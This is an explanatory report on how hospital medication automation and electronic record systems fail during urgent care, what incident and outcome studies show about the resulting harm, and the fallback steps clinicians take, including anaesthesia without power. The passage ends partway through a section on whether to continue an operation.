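# When clinical and pharmacy automation fails during urgent care: fallback procedures and staff readiness

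## The systems that prepare, dispense and check medicines, and how they fail

Clinical and pharmacy automation refers to the computer systems and machines that hospitals use to order, check, prepare, release, give and record medicines. It includes software that warns doctors about allergies, locked drug cupboards, mixing equipment, and infusion pumps with built-in dose limits. Any of these can stop or go wrong during a patient's treatment. Downtime is a period, planned or not, when staff cannot use all or part of a clinical computer system. A downtime procedure is the written steps they follow instead.

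How much a hospital loses in downtime depends on which tasks its automated systems were doing. PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer on the US government's patient safety website, divides a medicine's path into ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administration. When hospitals used paper orders, people did all four steps. A doctor chose the drug, dose and frequency, and a clerk read the handwriting and transcribed the order. A pharmacist checked for allergies and interactions and released the right quantity, and a nurse gave the drug to the right patient at the right time. Computers have since taken over most of the clerk's job and added checks to the others.

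### One injection, step by step

In an invented case, a patient in intensive care has a severe infection, and her blood pressure is too low to supply her organs with enough blood. The doctor decides to give her a continuous infusion into a vein of norepinephrine, a drug that tightens the blood vessels. Norepinephrine is a time-critical medicine, meaning that a delay of minutes or a few hours can cause serious harm. Treatment will start with a ready-mixed bag kept on the unit while the pharmacy mixes the next ones.

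The doctor picks the drug, the concentration and a starting rate on a screen. This electronic order replaced the handwritten sheet and the clerk who interpreted it, and it prevents misread words and numbers. *Medication Administration Errors* (MacDowell, Cabri and Davis, 2021) gives the example of a trailing zero, which can lead a reader to take "2.0 mg" for 20 mg.

Clinical decision support is any software that warns or advises clinicians. Before an order goes through, the software compares it with the patient's allergies, other medicines and the usual dose range to catch overdoses, known allergies and dangerous combinations. Doctors used to make these checks from memory and a reference book. Hospital pharmacies were slow to adopt AI. Almogaber's *Embracing technology in hospital pharmacy* summarises a 2023 survey by the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists that found advanced analytics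 in only 5.7% of hospitals. A year later, the survey team still called the growth of AI and predictive tools slower than anticipated, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Survey of Health-System Pharmacy Directors Has Mixed Message*. Both findings are old by the standards of AI.

The order then appears in a pharmacy queue, which has replaced paper delivery. A pharmacist still reviews the order alongside the patient's record, judging whether the drug, dose and route suit the patient and whether another medicine on the patient's list already does the same job. This review can catch an order that is within every software limit but still wrong for the patient.

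The next step is compounding, which means preparing a medicine for a patient, in this case by injecting a measured volume of norepinephrine into a bag of sterile fluid. Ward nurses used to do this mixing in the open. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, a study from China, describes how central pharmacies took over the job, with trained technicians working in cleanrooms. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit, sets an IV workflow management system as the minimum safety standard for this work in its *Guidelines for Sterile Compounding and the Safe Use of Sterile Compounding Technology* (2022). This software guides and records the preparation of injections with barcode scans, images or weights.

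The software calculates the volumes, which technicians once worked out by hand, and a scan of each vial and bag catches a wrong drug or diluent. A gravimetric check catches a wrong volume. The technician weighs the preparation, and the software divides the added weight by the density of the drug solution to get the volume. If the recipe calls for 4 mL of a solution that weighs 1 gram per mL, the bag should gain 4 grams, and a gain of 5 grams means the technician added 1 mL too much. ISMP advises setting up the system so that the label for the ward prints only after the last step is complete. Larger machines include automated compounding devices, which combine many ingredients in one container, mostly for intravenous feeding, and IV robots, which suit large batches.

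Pharmacists have come to depend on barcode scans. In focus groups at a children's hospital, reported in *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, they were unwilling to return to earlier practice, even though some injectable products arrived with an illegible barcode or none.

While the pharmacy works, the nurse fetches the first bag from the automated dispensing cabinet. This is a computer-controlled drug cupboard on the ward that opens the right pocket once the user and patient are identified. Pharmacies traditionally filled a cassette of single doses for each patient and sent it to a cart on the ward, according to Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Problems Associated with Automated Dispensing Cabinets* (2005). In the 2023 survey that Almogaber describes, 2.2% of hospitals had no cabinet, down from 5.9% in 2020.

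When a cabinet holds a patient's profile, the nurse sees the medicines that a pharmacist has approved for that patient. This catches wrong menu choices and orders that no pharmacist has reviewed. Removing a medicine before the review is called an override. Emergencies sometimes require an override, but it bypasses a safeguard. In a case from the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, nurses took two doses of the antibiotic piperacillin-tazobactam from cabinets before a pharmacist saw the order and noticed the patient's penicillin allergy. The patient was not seriously harmed.

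In barcode medication administration, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the bag at the bedside to confirm that they match the order. Nurses used to compare the wristband, label and chart by eye. Scanning catches the wrong patient, drug, dose or time. MacDowell and colleagues cite a study in which timing errors fell by 27% and other errors by 41% with barcode scanning and an electronic record.

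The bag then goes onto a smart pump, an infusion pump with a stored drug library that sets dose limits. Nurses used to work out the rate and key it in with nothing to stop a misplaced decimal point. The library catches a rate outside the limits if the nurse uses it, but MacDowell and colleagues report that use of the library as intended has ranged from 62% to 98%. In hospitals that have linked their pumps to the electronic record, the scan also sends the ordered rate to the pump. Hospital Pharmacist's Letter's *Pump Up Safety With Smart Pumps* estimates that the pumps could prevent half of the errors with high-risk medicines, and lists unclear warnings, alert fatigue and incorrect scans as remaining problems.

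The last system is the medication administration record, which lists a patient's ordered medicines and the doses given. The scan, or a pump with a two-way link, fills in the time and rate that a nurse once wrote by hand. A complete record helps staff notice a missed dose and keeps two nurses from giving the same one. Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat (2023), in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, judged that US hospitals had implemented two-way links poorly, so in many places a nurse still programs the pump or records the infusion by hand.

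### Four kinds of failure

In a total loss, every system the unit relies on stops at once. ECRI, a nonprofit that tests medical devices and investigates incidents, calls this kind of sudden, widespread loss "digital darkness". Suppose it happens an hour after the norepinephrine starts. The pump keeps running on its own battery, but the doctor cannot open the allergy list or the latest blood results, the pharmacy has no queue to work from, and the nurse has no record of how often the rate has changed.

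Losing one device is less serious than a wider outage, but it can happen at a bad moment. If the pharmacy scale fails after the technician has injected norepinephrine into the second bag but before the software has confirmed the weight, nobody can be sure how much drug is in that bag. ISMP asks pharmacies to keep emergency power for such equipment and to write downtime procedures that cover both hardware and software faults.

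When a connection is lost, the devices keep running but stop exchanging information. For example, the link between the patient record and the pharmacy's workflow software removes discontinued preparations from the technician's queue. If the link drops and the doctor then replaces the norepinephrine order with one for a stronger concentration, the old order stays in the queue. The technician scans the right vials for the old order, the weight matches, and the label prints, so the bag is made correctly for an order that has been replaced. Cabinets depend on a similar link. In *Safe Medication Practices* (2007), ISMP Canada recommended connecting every cabinet to the pharmacy's computer system so that a pharmacist could review each order before a nurse removed the drug.

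A silent failure is a fault in which the system still appears to work but omits warnings or gives wrong output. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a hospital where staff had stocked tizanidine, a muscle relaxant, in the cabinet pocket meant for tiagabine, an epilepsy drug. The cabinet opened the pocket assigned to tiagabine, so it repeated the stocking error. The two drugs have similar names and usual starting doses, and nobody noticed for days. One patient received four wrong doses, without ill effects. Faults can also begin in the device itself. ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026) includes recalls of glucose sensors that read too high, which can hide dangerously low blood sugar from a person taking insulin, and of an app that may stop updating its readings.

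Staff notice a total outage at once because their screens are blank, and a technician using a broken scale can see that it has failed. A lost connection is harder to notice because every screen stays on and every device passes its own tests. The only sign of trouble is that something expected doesn't arrive. A cabinet that has stopped receiving orders looks the same as a cabinet for a patient who has no new orders, and software that has stopped checking allergies shows no warning, just as it would for a safe prescription. Staff therefore don't start the downtime procedure, because they don't know that anything is wrong.

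Having several later checks helps less than one might expect, because some rely on the same information. The bedside scan compares the bag with the order, and a linked pump takes its rate from the order, so a wrong order passes both. A later check is useful where it draws on separate information. Scanning the barcode on the tizanidine package at the bedside would probably have exposed the mix-up, because the manufacturer's code did not depend on which pocket the package came from.

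Habit also makes failures harder to notice. One intensive care unit had three mix-ups between diazepam, a sedative, and diltiazem, a heart drug. It concluded that the cabinet had seemed to "confirm" the wrong choice because the drawer opened, and the nurse did not read the label. Small faults are also common. MacDowell and colleagues describe direct observation in four Dutch hospitals, where nurses worked around a scanning obstacle in more than two-thirds of administrations, and workarounds were associated with a threefold higher risk of error. A nurse who meets an unreadable wristband or a faulty scanner on most shifts has little reason to suspect that another failed scan is a sign of a more serious fault.

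Research offers limited help here. When ISMP prepared its compounding guidelines, its reviewers screened 111 abstracts and selected 46 articles for full reading, but none focused on the gaps that let errors through despite the technology. Organizations are only starting to collect cases involving AI. ECRI (2026) extended its problem reporting network to AI errors in August. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, has since urged buyers of AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). Deciding who can take a device offline matters because one that fails silently keeps running until someone with that authority stops it.

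### Failure in the middle of a procedure

If a cabinet fails while a nurse is preparing the evening tablets, the nurse can phone the pharmacy, walk to the next ward or give the tablets half an hour late. A patient on a norepinephrine infusion cannot safely wait, because the drug wears off within minutes and her blood pressure may collapse if the infusion stops. If 30 mL is left in the bag and the pump is running at 30 mL an hour, the team has one hour to find or make another bag while also keeping her alive.

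Divided attention does harm even when the machines work. MacDowell and colleagues link interruptions while nurses give medicines to more frequent and more severe errors, and a system failure is a long interruption. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes an error during a heart catheterization in which no system had failed. A nurse took a spoken order for Lopressor, which slows the heart and lowers blood pressure, but pulled Levophed, a brand of norepinephrine, from the next bin. The patient received a drug with nearly the opposite effect and needed a higher level of care.

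Operating rooms have fewer people to catch such a slip. ECRI notes that a single practitioner, such as an anaesthetist, typically prescribes, prepares and gives the drug there without another clinician checking it. Operating rooms also use barcode scanning, smart pumps and cabinets less than other critical care areas do. Their teams may therefore lose less automation in an outage, but also have less protection to begin with.

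### Causes of outages, and ECRI's ranking

ECRI's *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark* lists cyberattacks, natural disasters, power failures, vendor outages, software errors and internal system failures as the causes of sudden, widespread system loss. The kind of failure depends partly on the cause. A cyberattack can make every system unavailable at once, partly because a hospital may disconnect its own systems to contain the damage. A power cut may stop a whole building or a single machine, while a network fault tends to break the connections between devices but leave them running. Vendor outages matter more than they once did, because a hospital that rents its record system over the internet can lose it through a fault in somebody else's data centre. A faulty software update may have any of these effects, and it can also cause silent failure by changing how a program behaves without changing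 how the screen looks.

Failures can also spread, and ECRI describes outages that start in one system and then disable medication records, test results, supply tools and networked devices. This is plausible in hospitals whose systems pass data to one another, but ECRI names no specific outage and doesn't say how many have occurred.

ECRI ranked unpreparedness for a digital darkness event second among its health technology hazards for 2026, behind the misuse of AI chatbots. ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* ranked vulnerable technology vendors and cybersecurity third.

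These rankings are expert judgement. ECRI states that its topics are not necessarily the most frequently reported problems or the ones with the worst consequences, so second place does not mean that outages are the second most common or second most deadly technology problem in hospitals. ECRI's engineers, scientists and clinicians nominate hazards from incident investigations, laboratory tests, hospital visits, published research and conversations with clinicians and suppliers. They also consider the thousands of problem reports that ECRI receives. Staff from across the organization and outside advisers then choose ten hazards by weighing severity, frequency, breadth, insidiousness (how hard the problem is to recognize), public profile and preventability. Every hazard must be preventable to some degree, and any one of the other five criteria can be enough for inclusion. Because public profile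 counts, publicity about paralysed hospitals may have raised the rank of outages.

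## What incident reports and outcome studies show about harm

ECRI's ranking is a judgement about risk. Evidence of actual harm comes from incident reports, in which staff describe something that went wrong or nearly did, and from outcome studies, which compare patients exposed to an outage with patients who were not. Incident reports are better for understanding how an error happened, and outcome studies are better for measuring how much difference the outage made. Both are scarce. *What Goes Up, Must Come Down* (Lyon, Jones and colleagues, 2023) found only limited research measuring the effects of downtime. Most of it concerns the electronic health record, the shared computer record that holds a hospital's orders, results, notes and doses.

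### Errors

Larsen and colleagues searched 80,381 safety reports and found 76 events that staff had explicitly linked to electronic health record downtime. According to Davis in *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says*, the reports came from three years at a large health system in the mid-Atlantic US. Some of the downtime was scheduled.

Laboratory work accounted for 37 of the 76 reports (48.7%). The main difficulty was keeping each specimen linked to the right patient without the record's labels and tracking. Staff often had to take new samples, and results came late. Ordering and giving medicines came second, with 11 reports (14.5%). Most of these were about administration, including wrong doses and wrong drugs, but 11 reports are too few to show which medicines or steps are most dangerous.

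In 35 reports (46%), the hospital had no downtime procedure for the task or staff had not followed it. In another 21 (27.6%), a safety event occurred even though staff had carried out the procedure successfully. The remaining 20 fit neither group. People write safety reports when something has gone wrong, and a ward that copes well has little to report, so the 46% does not measure the share of wards that are unprepared. The researchers also saw clinicians inventing their own fixes, such as printing patient labels from an offline computer, and knew of no rigorously tested solution to the identification problem.

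Of the 80,381 safety reports, 76 described a downtime event, or about 1 in 1,058. This share is not a patient's risk of harm. Calculating that risk would require knowing how many patients were in the hospital while its systems were down and how many of them were harmed, whether or not anyone filed a report. The share also depends on how long the systems were down. A hospital with a little over 8 hours of downtime a year (out of 8,760) is down for about 1 hour in 1,058. If 1 in 1,058 of its reports concerned downtime, staff would have reported downtime events at the same hourly rate as events at other times. If it had only one hour of downtime a year, the same share would mean a rate about eight times as high.

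Reviewing charts after an outage can reveal errors that nobody reported. When the critical care computer system at King's College Hospital in London failed without warning, staff moved prescribing to paper, using an offline chart for each patient. They then compared the paper charts of 47 patients with the electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy (Mehta, Sloss and colleagues, 2019, abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*).

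Seventeen were prescribing errors, such as wrong frequencies, omissions and duplicates, and nine were administration errors. In five of those nine, the scheduled time for a dose had already passed and nobody had ordered an immediate one. Six of the prescribing errors happened because the offline chart did not show how often to give the drug. Mehta and colleagues counted nine critical medicines among all the errors, and five of them were in those six cases, so this gap in the chart accounted for more than half of the errors involving critical medicines.

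Pharmacists had double-checked 68% of the paper charts but could not consistently check the rest because of when the failure occurred. Mehta and colleagues do not compare the checked charts with the unchecked ones, so their figures do not show how much the checking helped. They also do not report how long the outage lasted or whether any patient was harmed.

They also did not count errors on a normal day, and another abstract from the same hospital suggests that this matters. Walsh, Metaxa and Mehta followed 79 patients who moved from intensive care to a ward. The two areas used incompatible prescribing systems, so staff had to prescribe every medicine again. In the first 24 hours, patients unintentionally missed 269 of 1,145 doses (23%). The two counts measure different things and can't be compared directly, but copying prescriptions from one system to another is clearly hazardous even without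 an outage. Some of the 26 errors may come from copying in general, which an outage forces staff to do in a hurry and for every patient at once.

### Delays

Delay is easier to measure than error because most hospital records are timestamped. Lyon and colleagues cite a study of two US hospitals in which downtime delayed test results by 62%.

*Clinical impact of intraoperative electronic health record downtime on surgical patients* (Harrison, Siwani and Pickering, 2019) examined six years of operations at the Mayo Clinic. It compared 4,103 adults whose surgery coincided with a downtime of more than an hour to matched patients whose surgery did not. Operating time was 10% longer in the downtime group, and the hospital stay after surgery was 4% longer. That would add about 18 minutes to a three-hour operation and 5 hours to a five-day stay. The review *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation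 and Barriers to Adoption and Use* gives confidence intervals of 8% to 12% for the increase in operating time and 1% to 8% for the increase in stay, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either.

In *Curbside Consult with Dr. Jayne 4/15/19*, a column on a health technology news site, Dr. Jayne (2019) describes 176 unscheduled downtimes across seven systems, including those for viewing scans, entering orders and keeping the anaesthetic record. There were about 29 a year, and the typical one fell on a weekday morning and left part of the system working. Dr. Jayne wondered whether so much practice at handling downtimes had protected the patients.

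Part of the extra operating time may come from how patients entered the study, because longer operations are more likely to overlap an outage. For example, a one-hour outage will overlap a two-hour operation if it starts within a three-hour window, and a four-hour operation if it starts within a five-hour window. The downtime group will therefore contain more long operations unless the matching removes the difference. The team matched patients by surgical specialty, urgency, physical condition, weekday and time of day, which probably removes some of the difference but not all. They did not match by year, although surgical techniques changed over the six years, and they cautioned against applying the results to other hospitals. In a comment under the column, Harrison called the paper "merely an attempt to make clinical anecdotes concrete" and hoped that other institutions would try to reproduce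 it.

Emergency departments cannot control how many patients arrive, so crowding builds quickly when work slows. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms (2019), in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, were already studying workload in three Swedish departments when the region's record system failed in November 2017. A software update was planned to take 44 hours, but the system broke down because the servers lacked the capacity for the new version, and total downtime reached 96 hours. Clinical staff had suggested a full-scale test beforehand, but the organization rejected it, mainly for lack of resources.

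All three departments wrote vital signs and urgent orders on paper as usual. They differed in how they tracked who was in the department and what each patient was waiting for, and in how many extra staff they called in. The table lists what Wretborn and colleagues recorded, with normal running first and downtime second.

| | Linköping (regional trauma centre) | Norrköping (community hospital) | Motala (rural hospital) |
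|---|---|---|---|
| Median length of stay | 3 h 56 min, then 4 h 15 min | 3 h 34 min, then 4 h 50 min | 2 h 47 min, then 2 h 51 min |
| Patients per bed | 0.42, then 0.48 | 0.71, then 1.59 | 0.45, then 0.47 |
| Staff ratings of high workload | 28.5%, then 38.4% | Not collected | 22.9%, then 41% |
| Fallback for tracking patients | Shared digital list | None | Whiteboard |
| Extra staff | A doctor, a nurse and an enrolled nurse | One doctor in the daytime | One doctor for triage in the daytime |

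The two larger departments, Linköping and Norrköping, slowed down, but the small rural one, Motala, did not. Norrköping, which had nothing to replace the computer's list of patients, did worst by far. Wretborn and colleagues suspect that the tracking list and the extra staff made the difference, but three departments are too few to prove it. Motala is also compact enough for staff to see most of the room. Its workload ratings rose more than Linköping's, so its staff may have kept patients moving by working harder, which they might not have been able to sustain through a longer outage.

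Staff had known about the update for more than a month and had used the backup routines during its planned part, so an unannounced failure could have slowed them more. The recorded times are also less certain than usual because staff wrote them on paper or in a spreadsheet and entered them later. The researchers did not measure errors or deaths. They cite earlier research linking crowding with worse care, so harm is plausible but was not shown here. When Lyon and colleagues cite this study, they give the worst of its three results, a 76-minute increase, as the result for a Swedish emergency department.

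### Deaths

Harrison and colleagues found no significant association between downtime and death within 30 days. This is reassuring about partial outages at a hospital used to them, but a study of this size could miss a moderate effect. If 2% of the comparison patients had died, or about 82 people, the downtime group would have needed about 109 deaths, a third more, for the difference to be statistically significant.

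Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organization's computers and demand payment, have increased deaths among hospital patients. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of attacks on US hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%. If 3 in 100 of them would normally have died, the attack raised that to about 4 in 100.

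The restriction to patients already in hospital matters because an attack can change who is admitted. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), patient volume fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. If an attacked hospital sends milder cases elsewhere, its remaining patients are sicker on average, and its death rate rises even if care is as good as before. That sorting does not affect patients admitted before the attack. For comparison, Neprash and colleagues used hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later and were presumably about as vulnerable.

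The systematic review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) relays two further findings from this work. The effect was larger for patients in intensive care and for those with several illnesses, and the estimated toll between 2016 and 2021 was 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients. Claims data show that a patient died but not whether a failure such as a late antibiotic, a missed allergy or an unreadable scan contributed, so the number of these deaths that involved medication systems is unknown.

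An attack on one hospital can also harm patients at hospitals nearby. Straw and colleagues cite research by Dameff's team, which found longer waits and more ambulance arrivals at emergency departments next to an attacked hospital. Pham's team studied patients taken to neighbouring hospitals after cardiac arrests outside hospital. Their rate of survival with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. The 4.5% could represent one such survivor among 22 patients, so the true size of the fall is uncertain.

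By contrast, Zhao's team found no difference in mortality or length of stay between years with and without a ransomware attack at a trauma hospital. Straw and colleagues suggest that such broad measures may be poor at detecting the harm. Using full-year data could also hide a brief rise in deaths. If deaths rose by a third for three weeks and then returned to normal, the total for the year would rise by only about 2%.

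### A catalogue of harms from cyberattacks

The review by Straw and colleagues is the broadest collection of cases so far. They searched five research databases for work published between January 2004 and July 2026 and narrowed 16,829 records to 59 studies from 13 countries. Those studies reported 132 harms. They also searched 3,408 health forums on Reddit and accepted 184 of the 779 posts they found. The two searches produced 316 patient-level harms in total, 58% of them from Reddit.

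"Harm" here includes deaths, injuries, and disruptions that clinicians on the team judged to be a risk to patients. A clinician confirmed that each Reddit post was relevant and did not come from a bot, but nobody confirmed that the event had happened.

Straw and colleagues list "pyxis/drug delivery systems" (Pyxis is a brand of dispensing cabinet) and anaesthetic machines among the outages that disrupted operating rooms, along with scheduling software and imaging. They also report that hospitals lost digital medication systems. They give no count of harms for any of these devices and do not describe what happened to a patient when a cabinet would not open or an anaesthetic machine stopped.

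Other accounts describe how missing information affects medication. Clinicians who lost a cloud-based chemotherapy system had to reconstruct doses from memory. If staff did not record an allergy at admission, they were unlikely to discover it later on the ward. Surgeons worried about operating on an older patient's fracture without knowing that the patient was taking a blood thinner. Laboratory delays made it hard to monitor patients on high-dose methotrexate, a toxic cancer drug. Choudhuri's team notes that intensive care staff often leave dose calculations and the logic of dose adjustment to computers. On Reddit, one clinician described needing six hours to get morphine orders for a dying patient, and a nurse reported having "already heard of two very serious related med errors".

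Another post alleges a silent failure in which a fetal monitor picked up the mother's heartbeat, staff mistook it for the baby's, and the baby had no brain activity after birth. In their abstract, Straw and colleagues present fetal deaths from monitoring failures as a finding, which is more than an anonymous post can support.

A catalogue like this can show that a kind of harm is possible and how one failure leads to another. A hospital could use it to ask whether its own staff would notice a monitor tracking the wrong heart. But it cannot show how often something happens or which device is the most dangerous, because a harm enters the list only when somebody writes about it. The specialties most affected also differ between the review's two sources. Emergency medicine, general surgery and oncology lead in the published studies, while psychiatry, neurology, general medicine and obstetrics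 feature more on Reddit. The 30 neurology posts came largely from people with migraine or chronic pain who could not get their usual treatment, and who may be more likely to use Reddit than patients in intensive care.

Straw and colleagues caution that the patterns are not estimates of frequency or magnitude. The same caution applies to CIPHER, the online tool they built from the data. It plots harms from the first hour of an attack to day 28 and gives each an impact score, but the team assigned those scores for a hypothetical hospital, so hospitals have to replace them with their own.

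### What the evidence leaves out

A serious outage can prevent staff from recording its effects. Haase's team, cited by Straw and colleagues, noted that staff usually report adverse events through the same computer system that the attack has shut down. Some staff on Reddit said they had kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. In a smaller example from Norrköping, Sweden, the department was too stretched to collect workload figures. A low number of reports may therefore mean that an outage went well or that staff were too overwhelmed to file them.

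Straw and colleagues conclude that the true scale of harm is probably greater than the published evidence reflects. That is a fair conclusion about the number of events, but it does not mean that the average outage is worse than the published cases, since hospitals and individuals are more likely to write about a disaster than about an uneventful few hours of working on paper.

Comparison groups are also rare. Of the 59 studies in the review, 40 used qualitative methods such as interviews and first-hand accounts. Straw and colleagues left comparison out of their search terms because they thought real cyberattacks offer no unexposed control group. Neprash and colleagues found a workable control group in hospitals that had not yet been attacked. Hospitals with good downtime logs could also use matched patients, as Harrison did.

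The strongest evidence on deaths comes entirely from attacks, which are a poor guide to other outages. An attack can keep many systems down together for weeks, whereas the planned downtime that Lyon and colleagues describe in Sydney lasted eight hours. It would be wrong to apply a 34–38% rise in deaths to an outage like that, or to use Harrison's result to predict the effects of a month-long attack.

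The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which crashed computers around the world, was caused by a faulty update to widely used security software, not by an attack. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports disruptions to nearly 1,100 services at 759 US hospitals, detected through internet measurements. But 58.5% of those services were non-clinical or impossible to classify. The measurements also showed only which services had gone offline, not what happened to patients.

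The evidence is thinnest for failures of a single machine. None of these studies isolates a jammed cabinet, a broken pharmacy scale or a failed infusion pump. Harrison and colleagues came closest, since most of their downtimes were partial, but they pooled seven systems and called for future work to separate them. The cabinet errors from Pennsylvania in the previous section involved cabinets that were working. Small failures probably escape notice because staff call the repair desk when a cabinet stays shut for 20 minutes, and file a safety report only if someone connects the delay with what happened to the patient. For now, the case for preparing for such failures rests mostly on what is already known about the drugs, such as the danger of letting a norepinephrine infusion run out.

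## The first minutes after a system stops during urgent care

Norepinephrine wears off within minutes, and a technician can rarely repair a fault that fast, so the team has to keep treating the patient by other means while somebody else deals with the machine. After an anaesthetic machine failed at their London hospital, Milne and Prior wrote a one-page plan based on this principle (*Developing guidance for the management of intraoperative anaesthetic machine failure*, 2022). The plan puts keeping the patient oxygenated and unconscious ahead of finding the exact fault.

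### The order of action

Three other sets of advice fill in the rest. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Mains electricity failure* (2018) is a British emergency card for operating theatres. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Risk Reduction Strategies for Clinicians* gives the US regulator's advice on failed pumps. AMC PSO's *Patient Safety Guidance for Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2017) comes from a patient safety organization for academic hospitals. Combined, they suggest this order for an operating room, emergency department or intensive care unit:

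1. Keep treating and watching the patient. One clinician stays at the bedside, calls for help, and checks breathing, pulse and blood pressure by hand if the monitor is blank. If a pump has stopped, a colleague fetches another.
2. Confirm what has failed and what still works. A look at the lights, monitors, pumps, phone and neighbouring beds helps to show whether the problem is one device or the whole unit. AMC PSO points out that early news of which systems still work can matter as much as news of which are down.
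3. Secure the next time-critical dose. Read the volume left in the bag, work out when it will run out, and send for the replacement now. If the pump is suspect, send for a spare pump too.
4. Name one person to handle the fault. This frees the others for the patient, and Milne and Prior cite evidence that anaesthetists may do poorly at identifying faulty equipment anyway. The FDA asks staff to take a suspect pump out of use, label it with the problem and set it aside.
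5. Switch to the paper record, all at the same moment. The first entries are the time, the patient's weight and allergies, each running infusion with its rate, and the latest doses of everything else. AMC PSO warns of the risk when some staff stay logged in while others have moved to paper.
6. Tell the pharmacy and the incident lead, who coordinates the hospital's response. The pharmacy needs to know the drug, the concentration and when the bag will run out. The incident lead needs to know what has failed, and should tell the team how long the failure may last.

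Five people can do most of these steps at once, but two people have to do them one after another, and they cannot delay the first three. In an emergency department, the first step is to quickly check every patient who is on a ventilator or a critical infusion.

The last step may need a runner. Straw and colleagues relay staff accounts of patients dying during cyberattacks while clinicians could not reach the colleagues they needed, because the attack had disabled phones, pagers or door locks. Some of their material is anonymous, but a runner takes little effort to arrange and could help if those systems fail.

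This order of steps is based on expert opinion. AMC PSO describes its recommendations as a consensus, and the Association of Anaesthetists states that its guidelines are not meant to be standards of care. Milne and Prior drew on staff experience and incident reports at one hospital. None of them tested different sequences against each other.

Experiments give better support for keeping a written checklist within reach. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* summarises three simulation studies. In simulated surgical crises, teams missed 6% of lifesaving steps with a checklist and 23% without one. On a simulated surgical ward, omissions of critical steps fell from 33% to 10%, and in a simulated intensive care unit, teams performed 9 key items instead of 7. Researchers mostly use simulation because real emergencies are rare and unpredictable, so these studies measure completed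 steps rather than patient survival.

Staff also have to use the checklist. Siddiqui, Ng and colleagues (2019) note in *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance* that people often do not use such aids consistently. Milne and Prior's hospital put laminated copies beside the anaesthetic machines in its day surgery theatres. Departments without their own checklist can adapt an existing one, such as the Stanford Anesthesia Cognitive Aid Program's *Emergency Manual* (2022), which has a page on power failure.

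### Anaesthesia without power or without the machine

A patient under general anaesthesia may depend on one machine to deliver oxygen, keep them breathing and keep them unconscious. When the lights go out, the machine may still be running, but staff may assume it has stopped and start squeezing a bag by hand.

In *How Do I Prepare for OR Power Failure?*, Holland, Hoaglan and colleagues (2016) ran two models of anaesthesia machine, a portable monitor and an infusion pump on battery until they failed. The equipment lasted about three to four hours, although the manufacturer promised only 30 to 90 minutes for the anaesthesia machines. Even with a flat battery, the anaesthesia machines delivered the set dose of sevoflurane, an anaesthetic gas, as long as fresh gas was flowing.

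Their checklist therefore starts with whether the anaesthetic machine and ventilator still work. If they do, the anaesthetist keeps using them. This leaves both hands free, avoids the lung injury that squeezing a ventilation bag too vigorously can cause, and means the anaesthetist doesn't have to switch to injected anaesthetics in the dark.

Royal United Hospitals Bath's *QRH Power failure TTT session plan* lists manual ventilation as one way to make the ventilator's battery last. In tests by Holland and colleagues, switching the ventilator off gained about an hour. Both are consistent with keeping the ventilator running at first and changing to hand ventilation when the outage looks likely to outlast the battery.

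The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) Newsletter (2016) summarises seven published cases of power failure during surgery. In one, during the 2003 blackout in the northeastern US, the anaesthetist could not see the ventilator's bellows in the dark and ventilated the patient by hand. Portable lights then showed that the bellows were working normally, and mechanical ventilation resumed. With a torch at the start, the anaesthetist might not have needed to ventilate by hand.

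If the machine itself has failed, Milne and Prior recommend a self-inflating bag, which can push air into the lungs even without an oxygen supply. A second anaesthetist draws up propofol, an injected anaesthetic, and then sets up an infusion. They also suggest considering midazolam, a sedative that blocks new memories, in case the patient becomes aware during the changeover. They concede this is contentious. Midazolam does not erase memories that have already formed, and it may slow recovery after day surgery.

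Hand ventilation tires the person doing it and can easily give too much or too little air, so a technician should meanwhile repair the machine or bring a spare. Intensive care units also need spares. *The repurposed use of anesthesia machines to ventilate critically ill patients* describes two anesthesia machines that failed suddenly while ventilating COVID-19 patients. Staff had to replace both urgently.

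Monitors are more likely than ventilators to shut off immediately, because many have no battery. The anaesthetist can feel the pulse, inflate a blood pressure cuff by hand and watch the chest move. The APSF Newsletter describes an operation on a neck artery in which the surgeon watched the artery pulsate until a portable monitor arrived. Holland and colleagues put a $60 kit in every place where their department gives anaesthetics. It includes a headlamp, a battery-powered pulse oximeter (a clip that measures oxygen in the blood) and a paper anaesthetic record, which would also identify the patient in an evacuation.

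Drugs can run out before batteries do. Dispensing cabinets need power, and Holland and colleagues warn that if several rooms switch to injected anaesthetics at once, they could quickly use up the readily available supply. Each room should stock enough drugs to start an injected anaesthetic and support blood pressure without anyone opening a cabinet.

### Continue, pause, simplify or transfer

Once the patient is safe for the moment, the team must decide how to proceed with treatment. The Association of Anaesthetists bases this decision on the reliability of the power supply, how much longer the operation will take and the patient's condition.

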